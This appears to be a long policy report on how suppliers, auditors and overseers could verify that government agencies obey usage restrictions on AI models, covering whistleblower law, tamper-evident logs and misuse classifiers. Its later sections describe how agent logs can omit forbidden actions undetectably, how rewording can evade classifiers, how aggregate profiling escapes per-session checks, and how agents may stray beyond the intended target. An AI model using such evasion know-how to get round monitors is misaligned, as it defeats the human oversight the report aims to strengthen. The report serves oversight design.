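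An agency may be able to exclude a reviewer without revoking the reviewer's clearance. It can decide that the reviewer has no need-to-know for a particular compartment. It can also end the contract, because companies can normally sponsor employees for clearances only if government work requires them. A dispute with one person can also affect that person's colleagues. Chris Krebs, a former official, had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company that employed Krebs, without accusing the other employees of anything.

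Cleared people also sign nondisclosure agreements that bind them for life, and some must submit anything they write about their work for government review before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped this review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. A supplier's reviewer who found a breach of the usage restrictions might need the agency's permission to describe it even to her own chief executive.

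### Turner's framework

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, drafted a policy at Google DeepMind that tries to preserve a supplier's ability to check compliance. He published it in August 2026, after leaving the company, as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It would require human control over each use of force and ban "untargeted profiling", meaning using bulk data to produce profiles or risk scores of people who are not already individual subjects of an investigation.

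The framework's wording leaves less room for secret interpretations than OpenAI's published contract does. Its definition of bulk data includes data an agency has bought. Under the framework, an agency "acquires" data as soon as the data enters a system where the company's model processes it, however the agency's lawyers define "collection". An agency that profiled 200,000 residents from purchased location records could not comply with the framework by secretly deciding that this was not surveillance.

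What the company may supply depends on how well it can monitor the model.

| Hosting | What the company can do | What it may supply |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor use, update classifiers and suspend service | All uses that meet the two restrictions, including support for targeting and analysis of individuals |
| The customer's premises, with a connection to the company | The same, through the connection | The same |
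| An air-gapped network | Nothing while the model is running | Translation, logistics and similar tasks, using models with other abilities removed and licences that expire after 12 months |

The company would also refuse any contract in which classification prevented it from monitoring use. Under these rules, it could not have supplied a general model for intelligence analysis on the terms Anthropic accepted for Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not see prompts or risk scores.

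A seven-member body inside the company would review contracts. At least four members would come from AI research, two would come from teams that work with government customers, and one would be an expert in another field, such as the law of war. Only two or three would hold Top Secret clearances. Turner leaves the majority uncleared so that classification rules don't constrain them. The cleared members would examine the secret details and give the others an unclassified summary of whether the deployment complies and why. If the others doubted the summary, they could ask a second cleared person, possibly from outside the company, to repeat the review.

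The body could not block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive could override its findings but would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report would give the number of overrides and the number of reviews limited by classification. These figures would reveal little about any operation, but the report would go only to the company's AI employees. The findings would be legally privileged, and only the company's general counsel could waive the privilege. The public would have no right to see the report or the findings.

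The framework also calls for a neutral third-party auditor, acceptable to both the company and the government, to verify compliance. It does not specify how the two sides would choose the auditor, who would pay, or which logs the auditor could read. Requiring both sides to agree protects each from a biased auditor, but also lets the government reject every candidate.

### Likely government objections

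The military would probably object most to suspension. The framework requires the company to be able to cut off a user within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to make sure suppliers can't do this to military systems without approval. Turner replies that the company must be able to suspend users but need not do so. Senior executives would decide, and they could restrict a single function if a full suspension might endanger people. A commander would still depend on their decision. The company could give up suspension and keep monitoring, but it might then have to wait until the contract came up for renewal to act on a breach it detected.

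The ban on using air-gapped models for targeting or profiling would hamper operations, because submarines and bases under electronic attack can't keep a permanent connection to a supplier. The department could instead buy from a less demanding company or run a model anyone can download, and the supplier that refused would learn nothing about how the department used the replacement.

The government would also resist sharing legal opinions. If a contract allows "all lawful use", the framework requires that the company's lawyers and cleared reviewers see the memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. The NSA's own inspector general struggled to obtain the opinions behind the President's Surveillance Program, so a private company could face even more resistance.

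The unclassified summaries may be the framework's weakest point. Turner's text treats them as the company's own work, outside the government's authority to classify. But Executive Order 13526 also covers new documents that paraphrase or restate classified information. If a summary said that officers had four seconds to review each target, and that figure came from a classified file, the summary would probably be classified too. A reviewer could more easily defend a bare finding of "non-compliant", although even that could be sensitive if the programme's existence were secret. Under the framework, members are promised outside lawyers and may stay silent when those lawyers confirm a serious legal risk, but these protections can't stop the agency from revoking a member's clearance.

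No company is known to have adopted the framework. According to its text, no major cloud provider had anything comparable, and Turner expected Google's cloud division to use any loophole to push deals through. Google's agreement with the department lets the government request changes to the safety filters, according to the April press reports. Under Turner's rules, the company could loosen a filter for legitimate operational reasons, but it would need the review body's approval to weaken the monitoring behind that filter.

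### The external auditors promised for December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a voluntary agreement of 29 September. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

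The auditors' job does not appear to include checking how governments use the models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they behave as intended), and risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An internal team checks these controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board receives the reports. An agency could therefore use a model that behaves as intended for mass surveillance, and the auditor would have nothing to report.

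Under the accord, the company's controls are supposed to cover deployment as well as training, so an auditor might get closer to classified use by asking whether the company's monitoring works on a classified network. For a deployment like Claude Gov, the auditor could report that the company can't read its own monitor's scores. Customers and the public would then learn of a gap in coverage, but not what the agency had done.

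The task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies is also close to the agencies that use the models. Stan reports that the Director of National Intelligence chairs it and that Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's restrictions, is a vice chair. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

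The companies will also hire the auditors who assess them, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that a credible market needs rules to keep careful auditors from losing work to careless ones. A government that wanted such auditors to check usage restrictions would have to give them clearances and access to agency logs. Preferably, someone other than the supplier or the agency would choose them.

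### Conclusions published without the evidence

An auditor with good access may still have to publish her conclusion without the evidence for it. For example, she might read an agency's logs and report that no analyst broke the surveillance restriction, but the agency might black out the list of systems she checked and the examples that persuaded her.

Readers couldn't repeat a cleared reviewer's analysis or tell how strongly the pages the agency removed supported it. She could help by stating how much of the key evidence was removed and whether the rest would support the same conclusion on its own. She would also be more credible if she had previously published findings against an agency that gave her access.

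### Embedded auditors

Most reviewers only visit an agency, but an auditor could work there permanently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) studies how governments could check compliance with an international halt on certain AI research. One of its 28 proposed mechanisms is to place full-time auditors inside the organisations most likely to break the rules. Its precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

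The same arrangement could work on a classified network. At five minutes per session, an auditor reading 160 hours a month could review 1,920 sessions. In the earlier example of a million sessions a month with 50 violations, a random sample of 1,920 would have only a 9% chance of including a violation. If the auditor sampled only from the 50,000 sessions that draw on databases about Americans, and 10 of the violations were among them, the chance would rise to 32%. If every month followed that pattern, the chance would reach 99% over a year.

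An embedded auditor would also learn things that no log contains. She could notice that a new program had started sending queries overnight, or that analysts had moved to another system because the first one prompted them for written reasons. And she would only have to learn once how the unit works.

She could also grow too close to her colleagues, or miss something in front of her. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, resident inspectors were on site while acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Plant workers found it during a repair in March 2002. The commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, partly to protect objectivity. An AI auditor would need similar rotation and an employer outside the agency. *Egan* would still apply, so the agreement could require that if the agency revoked her clearance, it explain why to a congressional committee and accept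 a replacement within days.

Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that their organisation is following the rules. In an intelligence agency, a network administrator, a lawyer and several analysts could each confirm that they know of no way to use the model without being logged. Concealing a violation would then require more people to lie. But the NSA said in 2009 that no single person had understood its whole phone-records system, so every signer could be honest and still be wrong. An embedded auditor could test the statements by asking the administrator to show every account and program that can call the model.

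## Leaks, whistleblowers and how past violations came to light

The analysts, engineers and lawyers who work inside an agency see more of what it does than even an auditor stationed there would. If one of them learns that colleagues are using a model to compile dossiers on Americans, they can report it in secret to an inspector general and then to Congress, or give the evidence to a journalist and risk prison. Two leaks, in 2005 and 2013, changed the oversight of American surveillance more than any known complaint made through official channels.

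### How a complaint reaches Congress

Congress created the official route for whistleblowers in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. This route is open to employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which covers a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse or a violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and get instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline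 for those instructions, and no court can review how the agency head or inspector general handled the complaint.

A breach of a usage restriction does not fit this procedure well. An analyst could fairly describe mass profiling of Americans as an abuse, but if it broke only the supplier's contract, agency lawyers might call the complaint a policy disagreement. Since 2022, however, only inspectors general have had the authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, Congressional Research Service). Misuse of a model for targeting at a military command might fall outside the 1998 act, which covers only intelligence activities. Service members can complain to any member of Congress, but the law that protects them provides no procedure for classified material.

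Congress made the 2022 change after a dispute over an August 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, because White House lawyers considered much of it privileged and the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it was not an urgent concern. The committees received it on 25 September, about a month after the inspector general sent it to the director.

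### Protection from reprisal

The 1998 act gave whistleblowers a procedure but no specific protection from punishment. President Obama added some protection by directive in 2012, and Congress wrote it into law in 2014 and extended similar protection to contractors' employees in January 2018. An agency may not dismiss people or revoke their clearances for reporting wrongdoing through an approved channel, which does not include the press. Enforcement is weaker, because an inspector general can investigate the reprisal and a panel of three may review the case, but the agency head can reject their recommendation. According to DeVine, a whistleblower who loses a clearance has no right to sue over it.

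The prosecution of Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helps explain why some insiders distrust official channels. Drake assisted a Defense Department inspector general's inquiry into waste on an NSA data-analysis project and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act over documents from his home. Their case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The charges did not concern his complaint, but Snowden later cited Drake's experience as a warning.

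Whistleblowers have had new reasons for caution since 2025. That September, Hegseth told senior officers that he would end anonymous complaints to inspectors general. Lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's actions to discourage whistleblowing, as Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*. In March, President Trump had ordered agencies to revoke the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for intelligence whistleblowers, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). A lawyer without a clearance can't read a classified complaint or discuss it in detail with the client.

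Some people still come forward. In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former FBI analyst, told a Senate subcommittee that officials had ordered investigations of protesters in Los Angeles solely because of their protected speech. According to Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), she objected internally, suffered reprisals and left the FBI, but her allegations are unproven.

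### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The employee alleged that Gabbard had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime, both for political purposes.

On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the employee gave notice that they wanted to approach the committees, a step that required security instructions from Gabbard. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found the allegation about the report not credible and still could not assess the one about the crime. This finding did not affect the employee's right to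 go to Congress. Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for the instructions at least once a month.

Eight congressional leaders saw the complaint on 2 February 2026, 241 days after the employee's notice. They had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. Much of this chronology comes from Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), in which the employee's lawyers quote a letter by Christopher Fox, Johnson's successor. The lawyers also wrote that nobody had told their client about the 9 June finding, although the 1998 act requires notice within three days.

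Fox attributed the delay to the complaint's complex classification, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. He called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. Fox had been an aide in Gabbard's office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). He would not have rated the complaint urgent himself. Newsday reported that Gabbard said she had thought the matter was closed in June and acted immediately when the inspector general's office told her in December that it was still open.

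The employee still had no instructions on 24 February, according to a letter to Gabbard from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, published by Warner's office (2026). They also wrote that her office had refused to show them the unredacted intelligence report, citing executive privilege.

The complaint may have had little merit, but the law gave the employee access to Congress either way. The official it accused controlled the last step, which was giving the employee security instructions. A Senate bill would instead require inspectors general to give those instructions within seven days of the employee's notice (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

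### Employees of AI companies

A cleared employee of an AI company with an NSA or CIA contract can use the 1998 procedure, and has been protected from reprisal since 2018. If the customer is a military command outside the intelligence community, a separate law protects contractor employees who report gross mismanagement of a defence contract or a related violation of law. None of these laws lets an employee give classified details to an uncleared manager.

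The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or "AI violations". An AI violation means a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Staff could report to a regulator, Congress or their own managers. Those who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days without a decision, sue for reinstatement and double back pay. A nondisclosure agreement could not waive these rights. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that such agreements currently discourage staff from approaching the government.

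The bill's main benefit for classified work would be the right to sue a company that fired an employee to protect its government contract. The bill covers only "lawful" disclosures, so staff with classified evidence would still have to follow the existing procedures. It does not mention clearances, and an agency that revoked one would probably not count as an employer. A breach of contract is not an AI violation under the bill, so to be protected, an OpenAI employee who reported that the department had broken the contract's surveillance clause would need a reasonable belief that the use was also illegal, or that someone had ignored a serious danger. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

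### The New York Times report of December 2005

On 16 December 2005 The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception at the centre of the President's Surveillance Program. The editors had held the story for more than a year after officials argued that publishing it would harm counterterrorism. One source, Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm, later said he had first approached an acquaintance on the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who would not discuss the surveillance. Prosecutors investigated Tamm but never charged him.

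President Bush confirmed the interception the next day. The Justice Department office that investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers opened the first official inquiry, into those who had approved the programme. Bush refused the office's staff the necessary clearances, so it closed the inquiry in May 2006 and could not resume it until November 2007. By then the administration had moved the surveillance under the FISA court. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702 and ordered the joint review by five inspectors general.

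Another leak had much less effect. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Two of the companies it named denied supplying records in bulk, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their involvement. The government admitted nothing, so readers had only anonymous sources to weigh against the denials. The programme continued for another nine years.

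### The Snowden disclosures of 2013

Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for a contractor, leaked documents that included a secret FISA court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over records of all its customers' calls. The Guardian published the order on 5 June 2013, and officials soon acknowledged the phone-records programme.

Snowden argued that official channels would not have protected a contractor. DeVine's history partly supports this claim, because contractors' staff could file complaints in 2013 but had no specific statutory protection from reprisal. The NSA said it had found no formal complaint from him, only an email asking its lawyers which kinds of legal authority took precedence. A complaint might have achieved little anyway, since the FISA court had approved the phone-records programme and the intelligence committees knew about it.

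A review group appointed by President Obama reported in December 2013 that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could have obtained the useful ones with conventional court orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its findings in January 2014. The June 2015 law that ended bulk collection also required the government to review significant FISA court opinions for release.

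### The dispute over harm

Officials said the leaks had done serious damage. In February 2006 CIA director Porter Goss told senators that recent disclosures had caused "very severe" harm to the agency's capabilities. A December 2013 Defense Intelligence Agency assessment called the scope of the knowledge Snowden had compromised "staggering". In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence matters unrelated to Americans' privacy. Someone who approved of exposing the phone-records programme could still object to disclosures about spying on foreign targets.

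Outsiders can't test these assessments well, because the public versions leave out nearly all the specific examples. The assessments also cover documents that newspapers never published. Snowden says he gave his documents only to journalists and took none to Russia. Admiral Michael Rogers, who became the NSA's director in 2014, said that some terrorist groups had changed how they communicated, but he declined to call the damage catastrophic. James Clapper called the leak the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. He also said that the government should have told the public about the phone-records programme from the start.

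Most of the clear public benefit came from leaked court orders and legal opinions, while much of the claimed damage concerned technical methods and foreign operations. An agency could publish its legal interpretations without revealing those methods, which would remove one strong reason to leak.

### Eleven violations compared

The table covers the main surveillance violations and disputed programmes from the earlier sections. "Overseer" here means a committee, court, inspector general or commissioner.

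| Violation or programme | Began | First overseer knew | Public knew | How the overseer learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegrams copied for the NSA | 1945 | 1975 | 1975 | Congressional inquiry, after a leak about the CIA | Committee hearing |
| President's Surveillance Program | October 2001 | October 2001 | December 2005 | White House briefing | Leak |
| FBI exigent letters | 2003 | 2006–07 | March 2007 | Audit | Audit report |
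| Bulk phone records | May 2006, under court order | May 2006 | June 2013 | Government application | Leak |
| Phone-records alert list | May 2006 | January 2009 | September 2013 | Self-report | Declassification after a leak |
| Misdescribed internet collection | 2008 or earlier | May 2011 | August 2013 | Self-report | Declassification after a leak |
| NSA searches for Americans | 2011 or later | By October 2016 | April 2017 | Audit | Official statement |
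| MI5's data handling | 2014 or earlier | February 2019 | May 2019 | Self-report | Ministerial statement, then a lawsuit |
| Carter Page applications | October 2016 | 2018–19 | December 2019 | Audit | Audit report |
| FBI improper searches | 2020 or earlier | By April 2022 | May 2023 | Audit | Declassified opinion |
| FBI filter tool | Unknown | By February 2025 | September 2025 | Reports ordered by the court | Declassified opinion |

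Overseers mostly learned of rule-breaking from the agency's own lawyers or from auditors, often two to five years after it began. As far as the public record shows, none first learned of it through a complaint under the 1998 act.

The leaks of 2005 and 2013 exposed surveillance programmes that some overseers already knew about. Self-reporting would not have revealed them, because the officials in charge considered them lawful. An agency with a secret definition of surveillance could likewise pass every audit of its language model, and the public might learn of the definition only from a leak.

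In the cases that overseers discovered after 2013, the public learned of the violations within about two years. The 2015 law on releasing FISA court opinions probably helped, although the court's opinion of March 2026 is still secret.

These cases can't show what share of violations each route catches, because the table includes only violations that someone found and made public. Suppose an agency commits 100 violations. Auditors find 50, and the agency corrects 40 of those in secret and publishes the other 10. Leaks expose another 5, and nobody finds the remaining 45. The public sees 15 violations and might conclude that leaks expose a third of all violations, when the true figure is 5%.

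Agencies sometimes correct problems in secret, as with the closure of the NSA's email-records programme in 2011. A second audit, such as the Justice Department inspector general's review of national security letters, gives better evidence of what self-reporting misses.

Past experience may also overstate how often insiders will expose misuse of AI, because a model can do work that once required many people. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden programme has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. With 200 analysts, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. If a model does most of the reading and only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

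## Usage logs and automated classifiers

A secret programme with only five participants may never produce a whistleblower, but the participants still have to send their questions to the model. If the agency logs every session, a checker can find the programme without help from an insider. The log has to be complete and unaltered, and the checker needs software to flag suspicious sessions because nobody can read a million sessions a month.

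### What a log entry should hold

A checker needs to reconstruct who asked the model for what, on whose authority and with what result. An entry for an imaginary session might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | One analyst's own account, 14:03 on 12 March | Whether this person may use the model for this work |
| Authority | A case number and a one-sentence reason | Whether the case exists and covers the request |
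| Prompt | A request to summarise a suspect's contacts since June | What the analyst wanted |
| Data and tools | Purchased location records, searched for two phone numbers | Whether the model used data about Americans |
| Output | The full answer | Whether the model profiled people the analyst never named |
| Model and settings | Version number, standing instructions, filter settings | Whether anyone had loosened a safeguard |

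Agents make logging harder. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses a software tool and reads the result, so one instruction can lead to hundreds of steps. If a million sessions in a month averaged 50 steps each, that month's log would have 50 million entries. The analyst cites an authority once, at the start, but hundreds of steps later the agent may look up an American whom nobody intended to search for.

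Each step an agent takes needs its own log entry, with the details of the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a sample entry for an agent that sends an email. It lists the user, the agent's version, the tool, the recipient, the attachment, the permission and the time. A draft internet standard from September 2026 requires agents to log the requested action, but not details such as the recipient. A log that meets only this minimum could show that an agent searched a location database 400 times, but not whom it searched for.

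### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect that a record has been altered, though it doesn't prevent the alteration. It uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). Changing one comma in the record produces a completely different hash, and the method relies on it being impractical to find two records with the same hash.

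The next step is to chain the entries. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry n covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ).

If someone edits an entry from 12 March, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later hashes that depend on it. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from 12 March onwards, and the forged chain will look valid.

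To make changes to its logs detectable, the agency regularly gives the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. The hash is 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the prompts. If the agency later rewrites records that the hash covers, the new hash won't match the one held outside. Sending a hash every hour instead of every day leaves less time to alter a record unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log the operator keeps within its own organisation still requires trust in the operator, which is why the hash goes to an outside party.

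To check one record in a simple chain, the checker has to work through all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The agency hashes every session, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single top hash remains. A tree with 20 levels has room for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sessions. To prove that one session was in the log, the agency supplies the session and one neighbouring hash from each level. The 20 hashes, at 32 bytes each, total 640 bytes. The checker combines the session's hash with these in order and compares the result with the top hash lodged earlier.

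This technique is well established. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

With a Merkle tree, the agency would have to fix the contents of the log before learning which sessions an inspector will draw, and the proofs for a sample of 10,000 sessions would take up only 6.4 megabytes. A committee that received a single session from a whistleblower could also ask the agency to prove that the log includes it. The agency couldn't do so if someone had deleted the session before the agency lodged the hash.

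A proof can still leak some information. One with 20 hashes suggests a log of between about half a million and a million sessions, so an agency that wants to hide its usage volume would have to add dummy entries. The agency should also add a random number to each real entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt and test the guess against the hash.

Privacy rules may require the agency to delete Americans' data from the log. The *aiAuthZ* design allows this because the hashes cover a digest of the contents, not the stored text. The hash chain can still be verified after the agency erases the text, but a later inspector can no longer read what the analyst asked.

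### Sessions that never reach the log

Hashes can show that nobody changed a record after the agency lodged the top hash, but not that the log includes every use or that the entries were true when written. If an analyst types a false case number, the hash check will still pass.

Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that a log, its signatures and the lodged hash cannot reveal a missing entry. In one history, an agent takes only permitted actions. In the other, it also takes one forbidden action and leaves it out of the log. All three records are identical in both histories, so no test that uses only those records can tell the histories apart.

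Zhao cites an experiment that showed the same weakness in practice. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into records kept by the software that runs an agent. The software's hash chain over its own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a similar recording system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

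The remedy is a second record kept by someone other than the unit being checked, such as a cloud company's record of calls to the model. On an air-gapped network, a separate office could run a gateway that every call must pass through. Zhao recommends fixing the decision rule before anyone opens the records. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable, rather than supported or contradicted, and say which record would settle it.

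Logging can also fail by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant only for internal use that switched off safety classifiers on platforms where contractors rated the company's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges without those classifiers. The setting also switched off the recording of suspicious exchanges, so finding them later required going back to the raw transcripts. This happened even though Anthropic had full control of its systems and good reason to want the safeguards on, and a classified network with several contractors could easily have a similar gap.

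### What access logs caught at the NSA and the FBI

Intelligence agencies have long recorded who searches their databases, with mixed results. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley about 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In one, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. In another, an employee listened to foreign women's calls over about five years and was caught because one of the women suspected him and told someone. Other employees admitted misuse themselves, and some cases may never have come to light.

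Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 2001, repeatedly searched the bureau's case system for his own name and address to learn whether he was under suspicion. The system logged his searches, but the bureau did not routinely review the logs.

The NSA's records of Edward Snowden's network activity were inadequate. The New York Times reported in December 2013 that investigators might never learn everything he took, partly because the agency's Hawaii site lacked up-to-date software for monitoring what employees did on the network.

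### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier can scan every session and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. This might have drawn attention to Hanssen's searches. Claude Gov's risk scores and the classifiers OpenAI describes could serve this purpose if a checker were allowed to see the results.

But violations are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly raises false alarms. Suppose it detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted sessions. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 50 violations, it flags about 48 violations and 10,000 permitted sessions. If p is the share of sessions that are violations, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

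pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

or about 0.5% here. At ten minutes each, reading all the flags takes some 1,700 hours, which is a month's work for more than ten cleared reviewers.

The classifier still helps a great deal. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain half a violation on average, compared with 48 among the flags. If one violation is enough to disprove a claim, a checker could read about 600 randomly chosen flags in roughly 100 hours and have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding every violation the classifier detected would take the full 1,700 hours.

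Published test results can mislead because violations are much more common in tests than in real use. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a monitor detected 95.4% of misbehaving agents, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. In the test set, where 8.1% of cases were violations, 60% of its alerts were correct. If there were 50 violations in a million sessions, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is, and compare monitors at a false alarm rate of up to 10%. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate would produce 100,000 false alarms a month in this example.

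### Measured results and how far they transfer

The best published results come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company writes rules in ordinary language, generates examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

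*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that needs less computing power. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The final version's first stage examines the model's internal activity instead of only its text. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. In 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness.

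At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the million-session example would produce only about 550 flags, or 90 hours of reading. The rate would probably be higher in intelligence work, where permitted and forbidden requests look much more alike. An earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), found that false alarms rose from 1.5% on ordinary chemistry questions to 26% on expert-level ones. If classified work set off a classifier as often as the expert chemistry did, the same million sessions would produce 260,000 flags. The same paper found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors, so the problem may shrink.

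A more persistent difficulty is that whether a request is permitted can depend on its context. In a 2026 account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful hacking can involve the same actions and differ in who is acting and with what authorisation. The company chose to block some harmless requests rather than miss dangerous ones. In surveillance, similarly, a request to map a person's contacts may be lawful only with a court order. The classifier would need the authority field from the log, and other software would have to check the case number against the agency's files.

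Nobody appears to have published how often classifiers detect surveillance by government analysts. A cleared team could measure this by secretly adding invented violations to the traffic and counting how many the classifier flags. The team should include requests that analysts have reworded to avoid detection, because people in a real programme would have months to learn which phrases get flagged.

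Even a supplier with access to its own traffic may examine only part of it closely. ai.rud.is (2026), summarising Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists monitors that cover all of some kinds of internal traffic but only about 0.02% of the least risky kind. After software filters out false alarms, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. Reviewers can manage that workload, but they will miss any real violations that the filters discard.

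### Rules that are easy and hard to classify

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider classifiers that one country might use to check another's AI. They point out that a ban on anything about cybersecurity is easier to enforce than a ban on use in offensive cyber operations. The first depends on the subject of the text, while the second also depends on what someone does with the answer. The restrictions in the American dispute differ from one another in the same way.

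| Restriction | What a single session can show | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| No use by the NSA | The account holder's agency | Easy, if the list of accounts is complete |
| No searches for people in the United States | Names, numbers and databases searched | Fairly easy, if the data identifies who is in the country |
| No dossier on an American without a court order | The request and the order's number | Harder, because someone must check the order |
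| No intentional domestic surveillance | The request, but often not the motive | Hard |
| No mass surveillance | Perhaps one ordinary search | Hard without combining sessions |
| Human control over the use of force | A recorded approval | Hard, because the decision happens outside the model |

Scher and Thiergart think a classifier that misses many violations could still be useful, because a serious breach would probably require many queries and a single confirmed violation would be damaging. In the running example, a classifier with only a 10% chance of detecting each of the 50 violations has a 99.5% chance of detecting at least one, if the misses are independent. But if all 50 use the same wording and the classifier doesn't recognise it, the checker finds none.

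They also stress that every input has to reach the classifier and that people have to check what it flags. For an international agreement, they suggest hiding the classifier's judgments from the country under inspection so that it can't learn to evade the classifier. An agency could similarly hide the judgments from its analysts.

Human control is hard to verify from logs because, as Zhao notes, records can't establish what an approver understood. A log can show when the software displayed a target and when an officer approved it. Forty approvals in three minutes would be strong evidence that nobody examined the targets properly, but even ten minutes per target wouldn't prove that anyone did, since the officer might have been doing something else. A log can at least link each approval to a specific target, so that approval to strike one building doesn't cover a strike on the building next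 door.

### Surveillance that appears only in aggregate

Suppose 200 analysts each ask a model about 50 different residents of one city in a month. Together they profile 10,000 people, but every session contains an ordinary question about one person. A classifier that labels each session separately could correctly mark all of them as routine and miss the profiling programme.

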